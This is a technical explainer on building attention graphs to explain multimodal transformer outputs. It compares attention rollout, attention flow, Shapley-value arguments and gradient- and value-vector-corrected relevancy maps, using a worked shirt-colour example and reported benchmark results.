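# Attention graphs as explanations of multimodal transformer outputs

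## From attention weights to a graph of tokens

An attention graph is meant to show which parts of an input led a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to produce a given part of its output. The graph's nodes are tokens, the units in which the model handles text and images. Its edges come from attention weights, the numbers that set how much of one token's information the model mixes into another's. A multimodal transformer takes in more than one kind of data. The models discussed here take an image and a question about it and write an answer, so their attention graphs link a word of the answer to patches of the image and words of the question.

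In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, most of them about vision-language or language-only systems, and found that attention-based techniques were the most common. They also noted that the field has no unified definition of a valid explanation, and that researchers have not thoroughly examined skip connections, which let information bypass the attention layers. Both gaps affect what we can conclude from an attention graph.

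### One sequence for image and question

For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. An image has no words to look up, so *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches of P × P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 336 × 336 image with 14 × 14 patches gives 576. The network flattens each patch's pixel values into one list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a fixed-length vector, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

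These vectors pass through an image encoder, which is itself a transformer, and a learned mapping then converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix for this mapping when they built LLaVA, an open model that appears often in the literature on attention graphs. The matrix converts each image feature into a vector of the same length as a word vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes a version that uses a small neural network instead of the matrix and places the resulting image tokens before the question. The language model then processes the image and word tokens as one sequence, applying the same operations to both.

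An edge to an image patch is an edge to the vector at that patch's position, which may contain information from other parts of the image. Inside the image encoder, each patch can exchange information with every other patch. By the time the vector for a shirt patch enters the language model, it may already contain information about the face above the shirt and the wall behind it.

The language model is a decoder, meaning it generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the sequence so far, selects one (in the simplest case the most probable) and appends it to the sequence. The appended tokens are called generated tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the question and the preceding answer tokens.

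### What an attention layer computes

The operation at the centre of all this comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At each position in the sequence the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the layer computes

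A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Z = AV

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions, which is large when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

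Entry A(i, j) of the attention matrix A is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and i is said to "attend" to j. Row i of Z is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of A. The weight therefore sets what share of a value vector enters the average, but it gives no information about the vector's contents or size.

A decoder adds a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later tokens. Before the softmax, the mask sets the scores of those tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become 0. "Causal" here refers only to token order. *What's in the Image?* (2024) explains that when the image comes before the question, information can flow from image tokens to question tokens and generated tokens, but not from the question to image tokens. This asymmetry depends on the order of the prompt, and Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA with the image placed at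 random before or after the first question.

Each layer runs several such computations in parallel. These are its heads, and every head has its own learned matrices and so its own A. The layer combines the heads' outputs through one more learned matrix and adds the result to the vector that the position already held. This addition is the residual connection, another name for the skip connection mentioned above. A feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, then computes a further vector for the layer to add. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the whole step, leaving out some normalisation, as

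hᵢ(ℓ) = hᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + fᵢ(ℓ)

where hᵢ(ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, aᵢ(ℓ) is the attention output and fᵢ(ℓ) the feed-forward output. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

Zhang and colleagues point out that attention is the only module through which positions communicate. This is the best reason to build a graph from attention, because within the language model the shirt patch can influence the answer only through attention edges. But even when an edge has a large weight, the information passed along it may make no difference to the word the model chooses.

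Reading the attention weights takes little compute, because it needs only a single forward pass (one run from input to output) through a frozen model, a trained model whose parameters stay fixed while someone explains it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a software library for running such models, says that the pass can return one array per layer, containing a square matrix for each head, taken after the softmax, and, if requested, the vectors at every position after every layer. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads thus gives 384 attention matrices for one input, and anyone who wants a graph must decide how to use them.

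### Two graphs from the same weights

One solution is to build the graph from a single layer. Each token is a node, and the edges come from that layer's attention matrix, either for one head or averaged over heads. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) builds its graph from the deepest layer and treats all earlier layers as supplying the context in which that layer operates.

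The layered graph has one node per token per layer, with the inputs counted as a layer, so a sequence of 600 tokens in a 24-layer model has 15,000 nodes. Each node connects to the nodes of the layer below, with the attention weights as edge weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) sets out this construction and corrects for the residual connection, through which each position also keeps its earlier vector. Attention weights alone omit this connection, so the paper adds the identity matrix I to the attention matrix A and rescales the rows to sum to 1, which gives 0.5A + 0.5I. The even split is a simplification, since the actual proportion between the old vector and the attention output varies with the position and the layer.

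Abnar and Zuidema built a graph across layers because positions in deep layers no longer represent single tokens. Information from different positions mixes at each layer, so a vector that began as the word "color" gradually comes to represent whatever information has collected at that position. In the six-layer network they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the attention weights above the third layer were close to uniform and showed no readable pattern. A single-layer graph is far smaller, and a person can view it whole, but anyone who uses one has to argue that the chosen layer is the right one and that its positions still represent the tokens they started as.

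In either graph, attention points from the attending position to the attended position, while information moves the other way. An arrow that represents a patch's influence on the answer therefore runs from the patch to the answer.

### Two candidate rows for one generated token

A graph that explains a generated token needs a row of the attention matrix for that token, and a decoder supplies two such rows. *LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting models such as LLaVA, gives an example in which the user asks "What color is the man's shirt?" and the model answers "The man's shirt is yellow." Suppose each word is one token and "yellow" is the token to explain.

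The model generated "yellow" from the vector at the previous position, where the input token was "is". The row for that position is the predicting row. Once the model appends "yellow" to its input, "yellow" also has a row, called its own row. This one-position offset is part of the decoder's design and applies to every generated token.

The predicting row records attention that contributed to the choice of "yellow". The input at that position is the word "is", however, so a graph with one node per token has no separate node for the answer. Using the own row gives "yellow" a node beside the patches and the words. But the model computes this row after choosing "yellow", in order to continue the sentence, so nothing in it can have contributed to the choice. If the answer ends with the explained token, the row does not exist until someone feeds the token back in and runs the model again.

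Papers differ in which row of the attention matrix they use for a predicted token. Zhang and colleagues use the row of the last input position, from which the model predicts the answer. Rohekar and colleagues insert the prediction into the sequence, run the model again and use the matrix from that second pass. Their recommendation example uses a model that fills in a blank, so the prediction goes into the position that produced it, without the offset that occurs in a decoder. Stan and colleagues, who apply the method to LLaVA, select the tokens with the highest attention values "for yellow", which could mean either row.

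### The shirt example and the meaning of "explains"

The shirt question can be simplified to three positions: a patch of the shirt (1), the question word "color" (2) and the answer position (3). The weights below are invented for one head in one layer. Row 3 can stand for either candidate row because the arithmetic is the same.

| Position that attends | to the shirt patch (1) | to "color" (2) | to the answer position (3) |
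|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt patch (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "color" (2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer position (3) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The mask sets the weights above the diagonal to zero. It also fixes the first row, because the shirt patch can attend only to itself. Scores of 0, 0 and about 0.69 would produce the third row, because their exponentials are 1, 1 and about 2. The output at the answer position is the sum of a quarter of the patch's value vector, a quarter of the word's and half of its own.

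The answer position attends equally to the patch and to the word "color", so row 3 alone doesn't show which of them explains the answer. Row 2 shows that "color" also attends to the patch. If the layer below had the same weights, part of what the answer position takes from "color" would be information about the shirt. The explanation also depends on the question. Someone who asks why the model wrote "yellow" and not "purple" probably wants to know about the patch, while someone who asks why it named a color and not a fabric wants to know about the word.

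A faithful explanation is one that matches what actually produced the model's output. It differs from a plausible explanation, which merely looks right to a person. A heat map that lights up the shirt is plausible whether or not the model used the shirt. (Causal discovery, the statistical search for cause-and-effect graphs, has a "faithfulness assumption" of its own. That is a condition on data and has nothing to do with whether an explanation is faithful.)

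One can find out what produced an output by intervening, which means setting some part of the system to a chosen value and letting everything downstream run as usual. The resulting change in the output is the causal effect. When Stan and colleagues recolored the man's shirt in the image purple and then green, LLaVA's answer changed to match, so the shirt's color had a causal effect on the answer. They also kept a photograph of a garbage truck fixed and varied the wording of a question about its door. LLaVA answered that the door was open in one case and closed in the other, so the wording also had a causal effect. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, treats attribution as a way to identify which inputs matter and causal validation as a separate step that tests whether the findings are causal.

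A counterfactual is narrower than a general claim about interventions. It describes what would have happened in one case that has already occurred, with this photograph, this question and the answer "yellow", if one thing had been different and all else the same. Nobody can observe this directly for people or economies. For a frozen model that always picks the most probable token, a researcher can rerun the same input with only that change and observe the answer, after choosing a replacement for whatever was removed. Attention weights from the original pass don't include the result of such a rerun, and approaches to attention graphs differ on what, if anything, can substitute for it.

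On the first view, an edge is a share of the information passed or a capacity for passing it, and researchers trace attention through all the layers back to the input, as Abnar and Zuidema do with rollout and flow. On the second view, raw weights need correcting, either by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a weight, or by the value vectors that the weights multiply. On the third view, proposed by Rohekar and colleagues, the attention matrix encodes a causal structure over the tokens, and statistical tests on the matrix can recover the edges. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) extends this view to models that play Othello and chess. On the fourth view, an edge counts only after an intervention, such as the attention knockout of Zhang and colleagues, in which the experimenter blocks the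 edge and measures what happens to the answer.

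## Following attention through every layer

A vector in an upper layer mixes information from many positions, so identifying which inputs contributed to an answer requires following the attention weights down through every layer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a position to the inputs. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. Both use the weights from a single forward pass and need no gradients.

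Following attention through every layer assumes that an attention weight measures a share of information. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) presents FlowTracer, a flow method for text models that treats each weight as the proportion of information one token takes from another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout for image classifiers on similar grounds, arguing that it stays closer to the forward pass than gradient-based methods do because attention matrices are part of the pathway the model uses.

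Recent evidence also suggests that indirect routes matter. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a vision-language model that reasons in words before it answers, so image information can reach the answer through words generated earlier. In one example, the decisive evidence was an officer's cap. Scoring only direct links ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following the single strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all routes ranked it 2nd. The edges in its graph also account for value vectors, so the example supports adding up routes more than it supports using raw attention weights.

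### Rollout as a product of matrices

The best argument for rollout is that it is exact for a simplified transformer. Suppose that attention passes on the vectors it reads unchanged and that there are no feed-forward networks. With the vectors of all positions stacked as the rows of H, a layer with attention matrix A turns H into H + AH = (I + A)H, where I stands for the residual connection. After L layers the vectors are

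(I + A_L) ··· (I + A₂)(I + A₁)H

and each row of the product in front of H lists how much of every input vector has ended up at one position. The rows of I + A sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them, which gives M = 0.5A + 0.5I for each layer. Halving scales all entries alike and leaves their proportions unchanged. The rollout is then

R = M_L ··· M₂M₁

In a model with several heads, they first average A over the heads.

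In the shirt example, M has the rows (1, 0, 0) for the patch, (0.25, 0.75, 0) for "color" and (0.125, 0.125, 0.75) for the answer position. If two layers both have these weights, the answer position's row of R is (0.25, 0.1875, 0.5625). Each entry is a sum over routes through the middle layer, and each route contributes the product of its two weights:

| Route from the answer position down to an input | Weights | Product (rollout) | Smaller weight (flow) |
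|---|---|---|---|
| answer → patch → patch | 0.125, 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| answer → "color" → patch | 0.125, 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.125 |
| answer → answer → patch | 0.75, 0.125 | 0.09375 | 0.125 |
| answer → "color" → "color" | 0.125, 0.75 | 0.09375 | 0.125 |
| answer → answer → "color" | 0.75, 0.125 | 0.09375 | 0.125 |
| answer → answer → answer | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

The patch ranks above the word "color" because some attention reaches the patch through "color". If "color" attended only to itself, the patch and the word would each get 0.21875. Its attention to the patch moves 0.03125 from the word to the patch. The two tie in row 3 of a single layer's weights, so rollout shows a difference that row 3 alone could not.

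### Flow as a maximum-flow problem

A flow network is a graph in which every edge has a capacity. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and the amount entering each node other than the source and the sink must equal the amount leaving it. The maximum flow is the largest total that can travel from source to sink. For each input token, attention flow computes the maximum flow from the position being explained (the source) to that token (the sink), using the entries of M as capacities.

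With two layers, the routes to any one input share no edges, so the total flow is the sum of what each route can carry, which is limited by its lower-capacity edge. The last column of the table therefore gives 0.375 for the patch, 0.25 for the word and 0.75 for the answer position. In deeper networks routes overlap, and adding them up would exceed the capacity of the shared edges, so the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The three values sum to 1.375 because the flow for each input is computed separately, with the full capacity of every edge available each time. Dividing each value by this sum gives about 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55.

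The patch again ranks first because of the route through "color", but this time that doesn't lower the word's score, because flow measures the most that could have passed from each input and doesn't divide a fixed total among the inputs. For this reason, Abnar and Zuidema call rollout the stricter method. In their examples, rollout gave most of its weight to a few tokens, while flow spread its values over a set of tokens.

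Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of rollout as O(d·n²) and of flow as O(d²·n⁴), where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For 600 tokens and 24 layers, ignoring constant factors, rollout takes about 8.6 million steps and flow about 75 trillion. A single image can supply most of those 600 tokens, so flow's running time is a much bigger problem in multimodal models than it was for the short sentences on which they tested it.

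### What the original experiments found

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their six-layer network for predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. The network, an encoder with eight heads per layer and no causal mask, was right 96% of the time. The task is suitable for testing the methods because the word that determines the answer is known in advance. For example, after "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key".

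For comparison, they used ablation, replacing each input token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They also computed the gradient of the output with respect to each input token. For 2,000 sentences, they measured the rank correlation between the tokens' attention scores and each of these two scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

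| Method | Ablation, layer 1 | Ablation, layer 3 | Ablation, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, tracing more than doubles the agreement with ablation, which supports the claim that raw weights in upper layers are misleading. But the first layer's raw weights reach 0.69, almost the same as rollout over all six layers, so on this task looking at layer 1 alone would have worked about as well.

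The results on pretrained models are weaker. For DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients on 100 sentences were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema also gave BERT, a larger model of the same family, two sentences with a missing pronoun and checked whether attention was higher for the person whose gender matched the pronoun BERT predicted. Flow matched the prediction in both sentences and rollout in one.

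### Flow in a decoder

All of these models were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favor early tokens in a decoder, and the shirt example shows how strong the effect can be. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it. If 24 layers all had the example's weights, rollout would give the patch 99.5% of the total. If the question came first and the weights stayed the same, the word "color" would get that 99.5% instead.

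*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) builds flow networks for decoders. Edges run only from earlier to later positions, and the network ends at the top-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. For models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as translation models, the method connects the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer.

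They also rescale the flows. They say that tokens predicted later have more incoming edges and so an advantage, which is the opposite of the bias that Abnar and Zuidema described. They require what they call positional independence, meaning that if all weights equal c, every token should get a flow of c. The divisor they print is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, n the position of the predicted token and m the position of the input token. The two m terms cancel, so the formula scales all input tokens alike and can't change their order. With equal weights and at least two layers, the flow from token m is c(n − m). Earlier tokens therefore get more flow, not less, and dividing by n − m would meet the requirement. In the shirt example, this divides the patch's 0.375 by 3 and the word's 0.25 by 2, giving 0.125 for both. The patch loses its lead because the extra route that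 produced it exists only for a token that comes before "color".

Metzger and colleagues tested two text decoders, GPT-2 and DialogPT, and found that the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input. They suggested that DialogPT may have learned this from short conversations on Reddit. The causal mask would produce the same pattern without such learning, and so would attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention but carry little relevant content.

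The flow still shifted sensibly as the text went on. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is" with "doctor", the flow moved heavily towards "profession".

### The Shapley claim

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give flow a firmer theoretical basis by connecting it to the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its players. Each player's share is the average amount it adds on joining the group, taken over every possible joining order. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that flows are Shapley values if the players are all tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They also argued that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values,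 except in degenerate cases.

Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the other tokens of its layer unchanged. Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this is false, because two tokens can depend on the same limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the shirt example, the patch alone can supply a flow of 0.375 and the word alone 0.25, but together they can supply only 0.5, since both have a route through the same edge between "color" and the answer position. The word adds 0.25 if it is added first and 0.125 if it is added after the patch. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, add that a maximum flow is often not unique. In the shirt example, a maximum flow to all three inputs at once can give the patch anything from 0.125 to 0.375. They change the problem so that it has one solution.

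Metzger and colleagues give a version of the claim that holds. They compute each token's flow separately and define the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then adds its own flow to any group it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value. They rightly call this result trivial, because any list of scores would be Shapley values if the payoff were defined as their sum. The Shapley label therefore gives no extra reason to believe that flow matches what the model did. Even in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's account, the payoff is an amount of attention flow, not the correctness of the answer.

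### Heads, residual share and early layers

Critics of rollout and flow object to the simplifications that both methods make before they trace anything.

Averaging over heads can hide a head that does something specific. If one head of 16 gives a patch a weight of 0.8 and the others give it none, the average is 0.05. Metzger and colleagues found a case of this in RoBERTa, a text model they used to classify sentiment. The model labeled "John is a good killer" as negative, and adding a smiling emoji changed the label to positive. "Killer" still ranked highest among the ordinary tokens in the averaged flow, although the emoji had changed the result. They found heads whose entire flow went to the emoji only when they computed the flow for each head separately.

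Abnar and Zuidema reply that heads don't work in isolation, because each layer combines their outputs before passing them to the next. To study one head, they use its own weights in the layer of interest and averaged weights in all the layers below. This resolves the objection only for the layer of interest, since the lower layers are still averaged.

The objection is stronger for multimodal models. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that heads in the middle and later layers move the most image information into text tokens, and that a few of them do so across many different inputs. A plain average gives these heads the same weight as the rest. In *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*, Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025) weight each head by how strongly it attends to image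 tokens. They use rollout to locate objects in video, and score the result by how well the predicted region and its outline match the true ones. With Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, weighting the heads raised the score from 68.4 to 75.2 on one dataset and from 56.8 to 63.9 on another.

The equal split between a position's old vector and its attention output is also open to doubt. In the simplified transformer, it follows from the assumption that attention passes vectors on unchanged. A real model multiplies them by learned matrices, which can make the attention output much larger or smaller than the vector it is added to. In the shirt example, two layers of rollout with no residual share give the patch twice the word's score. The ratio falls to 1.33 with an equal split and to 1.05 with a residual share of 0.9. The patch scores higher in all three cases, but how much higher depends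 almost entirely on the chosen share.

Abnar and Zuidema defend the split only as a simplification, and their results suggest it can do harm. In the first layer, raw attention and rollout differ only in the residual term, and adding it lowered the correlation with ablation from 0.69 to 0.32. Some later methods drop the term, while others, including ALTI, calculate each token's contribution from the attention block itself.

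Another complaint is that the early layers add noise. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that tracing scores back to the first layers of vision transformers gave noisy maps, and that multiplying small numbers across many layers can leave scores close to zero. On one model, ALTI combined with rollout produced maps that were nearly all zeros and did worse than random scores. Scores from plain attention rollout can't vanish this way because its rows always sum to 1.

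Their remedy replaces the product over layers with a sum. They apply an attribution method to the network from layer l to the end, for different values of l, and add up the resulting maps. PLUS uses every layer as a starting point, while SkipPLUS uses only those from the middle layer onwards. In tests on three image classifiers, one trained on bone X-rays, both versions improved the attention-based methods they examined.

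A map that skips the early layers and starts at the middle, however, shows which positions mattered at that layer, so one must assume that those positions still represent their original patches. Rollout was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. The middle is also not always the best place to start. Han and colleagues started their rollout at the first quarter, the middle and the third quarter of two language models' layers. The middle scored best on one dataset for both models, and the third quarter scored best on the other.

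Rollout and flow each give the same map for every possible answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* notes that rollout estimates what contributes to the classifier's output position, whichever class scores highest. The same holds for the predicting row in a decoder. Its attention weights are fixed before the model chooses between "yellow" and "purple", so neither method can explain why the model wrote "yellow" rather than "purple".

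### Use on multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use rollout on current multimodal models, usually in a modified form. Han and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision. They consider the raw maps too noisy to use directly, so they compute a second map with a prompt about the background and subtract it from the map for the object. On one dataset, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 14.5 to 25.3 for regions read directly from attention. Their scores measure whether the map finds the object, which it can do without showing what produced the answer.

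*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rollout inside the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3 to find which image regions feed into each of the 256 image tokens passed to the language model. This addresses the problem that an image token may contain information from elsewhere in the image. The method uses only the last few layers and the most focused heads, which are two of the fixes described above.

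Yuan and colleagues compared rollout, FlowTracer and other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using six sets of visual reasoning problems. They removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how fast the likelihood of the model's original response fell, then restored tokens in the same order and measured how fast it recovered. When they ranked image patches alone, rollout did better than FlowTracer at recovery on five of the six sets but worse at removal on all six. Their own method, which adds up routes over edges corrected with value vectors, beat both on every set. When they ranked image and text tokens together, rollout's removal score was the worst or second worst of the eight methods on five sets.

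## Correcting attention weights with gradients and value vectors

Rollout and flow treat attention weights as shares of information but leave out the value vectors, which carry that information. In the shirt example, suppose that the patch, the word "color" and the answer position all have the same value vector v. The answer position's weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so its attention output is 0.25v + 0.25v + 0.5v = v. Each row of weights sums to 1, so any other weights would also give v. The model would produce the same answer whether the patch got all of the attention or none, but the patch's rollout score would differ.

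On the second view of attention graphs, a weight can be used as an edge only when combined with the value vector it multiplies and a gradient, which measures how the output responds. Suppose now that the three value vectors differ and each contains two numbers. The first number adds to the model's score for "yellow" and the second to its score for "purple". The model answers with the higher-scoring word.

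| Position | Weight | Value vector | Weight × length | Weight × gradient for "yellow" | Weight × gradient for "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt patch | 0.25 | (3, −4) | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
| "color" | 0.25 | (−4, 3) | 1.25 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Answer position | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The column for "yellow" adds up to 0.25 and the column for "purple" to −0.25, so the model writes "yellow". The last three columns show the same weights corrected in different ways.

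### The length of the value vector

The oldest of these corrections multiplies each attention weight by the length (norm) of the vector it scales. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) defines the corrected weight as ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In the table, the answer position has the highest raw weight but the lowest corrected weight because its value vector is short.

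*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors than other tokens. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the attention output, twice the length added by a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. A graph built from GPT-2's raw attention weights could therefore rank these two edges in the wrong order.

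However, a vector's length does not indicate its direction. The patch and the word "color" both get 1.25, although one raises the score for "yellow" and the other lowers it. The correction also fails when all value vectors are equal, because it multiplies every weight by the same length.

Yuan and colleagues handle the case of equal vectors better. For each input token, they subtract the average value vector of its modality (image or text), leaving only what distinguishes the token. They then measure how closely the remainder aligns with the attention output at the receiving position, and set negative values to zero. If all value vectors were equal, nothing would remain after the subtraction, so every edge would be zero, as it should be.

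### Gradients and the sign of a contribution

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout can't distinguish positive from negative contributions. It adds a token's contribution to the total whether the token supports the answer or counts against it, so contributions that should cancel produce a high score.

Gradients add the sign that attention weights lack. Let y be the model's score for "yellow". The gradient of y with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which y changes as that weight increases. In the example, this gradient is the first number of the value vector, so increasing the patch's weight raises y and increasing the weight on "color" lowers it. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to zero gives (0.75, 0, 0.5) for "yellow". The same steps with the score for "purple"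 give (0, 0.75, 0). Unlike rollout and flow, this method gives an explanation that depends on the answer.

Using gradients also determines which row of a decoder's attention matrix to read. The model computes the row for "yellow" itself after it has scored "yellow", so the score y doesn't depend on that row and the row's gradients are all zero. Only the row for the position that predicts "yellow" and the rows that feed into it can contribute.

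But gradients don't help when the value vectors are equal. Every weight in a row then has the same gradient, so multiplying the weights by their gradients gives results proportional to the raw weights. This happens because the gradient is computed as if each weight could change alone, but under the softmax one weight can rise only if others fall. The gradient with respect to the scores that enter the softmax would be zero in this case.

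### Relevancy maps for images and text

The 2021 method combined the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output's score backwards through the network while keeping its total constant. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), dropped the propagation and extended the method to models that process images and text in separate streams. For each layer they compute

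Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A contains the gradients of the chosen answer's score, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. A head whose attention doesn't affect the answer adds little to this average, unlike in rollout, where every head counts the same.

The method keeps four relevance matrices. R_tt holds the relevance of text tokens to each other, and R_ii does the same for image tokens. Both start as the identity matrix because each token at first contains only its own information. R_ti holds the relevance of image tokens to text tokens and R_it the reverse, and both start at zero. The method then updates all four matrices at each attention layer, in the order of the forward pass.

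When tokens of one modality q attend to each other, and k is the other modality, the updates are

R_qq ← R_qq + ĀR_qq

R_qk ← R_qk + ĀR_qk

The first rule passes on relevance that the tokens have gathered within their own modality, and the second passes on relevance gathered from the other modality. For example, if the word "shirt" attends to "color", and "color" has already taken in information from a patch, then "shirt" gets a share of that patch's relevance.

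When tokens of modality q attend to tokens of modality k, a step known as cross-attention, the updates are

R_qk ← R_qk + (R̄_qq)ᵀ Ā R̄_kk

R_qq ← R_qq + ĀR_kq

Tokens at both ends of a cross-attention edge are already mixtures of other tokens, so the first of these rules spreads the edge's relevance over the tokens that went into them. The second accounts for information that returns to where it came from, as when a word attends to an image token that had earlier absorbed part of the question. The bars mark matrices normalized by subtracting the identity matrix, scaling each row to sum to 1 and adding the identity back. The gradient products are usually small, so without this step a token's relevance to itself would far outweigh the relevance of the other tokens mixed into it.

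A model that puts image and text tokens in one sequence needs only the first rule, R ← R + ĀR. The right side equals (I + Ā)R, so the rule is rollout with corrected weights and without the halving. After one layer of the shirt example, the answer position's row changes from (0, 0, 1) to (0.75, 0, 1.5).

Setting negative edges to zero also cuts every route through them. If "color" had taken in information favoring "yellow" from the patch, the zero on the edge to "color" would remove that contribution too.

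### Tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on two models that answer questions about images. LXMERT processes image and text in separate streams joined by cross-attention, and VisualBERT processes them as a single sequence. For 10,000 questions, they removed tokens of one modality step by step and measured the area under the accuracy curve. If the map is good, the area is small when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first, because accuracy falls quickly, and large when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first.

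| Test | Relevancy map | Earlier method (with propagation) | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image, highest first | 51.10 | 52.75 | 54.17 | 57.23 |
| LXMERT, image, lowest first | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 | 58.64 |
| LXMERT, text, highest first | 21.61 | 21.68 | 32.56 | 39.29 |
| LXMERT, text, lowest first | 48.70 | 48.24 | 38.32 | 32.05 |
| VisualBERT, image, highest first | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 | 58.41 |
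| VisualBERT, image, lowest first | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 | 67.44 |
| VisualBERT, text, highest first | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 | 40.77 |
| VisualBERT, text, lowest first | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 | 40.93 |

The relevancy map beats both rollout and raw attention in all eight tests. Its lead is large for text and small for images, partly because both models can often answer correctly from the question alone, so removing the image lowers accuracy less. But for VisualBERT, which is more similar to LLaVA because it uses a single sequence, the map improves on raw last-layer attention by only about one point on images, and the earlier method does slightly better in one of the two image tests. The image tokens in these models also represent object regions found by a separate detector, rather than patches in a grid.

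In *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) argue that Chefer and colleagues define the first cross-attention rule without justifying it, and that the normalization adds noise. One version of their method differs from Chefer and colleagues' only in omitting the normalization and using the simpler rule R_qk ← R_qk + ĀR_kk. They compared the two methods on DETR, an object detector, by turning each map into an outline of the detected object.

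With the standard automatic threshold for separating object from background, the original rules scored 13.1 in average precision and the simpler ones 11.6. With 0.3 times that threshold, the simpler rules did better, scoring 8.9 against 7.1. Cui and colleagues chose the lower threshold because they judged by eye that its outlines matched the maps best. So the experiment shows mainly that the ranking depends on the threshold. The dispute doesn't affect LLaVA and similar models, which need only the rule for a single sequence.

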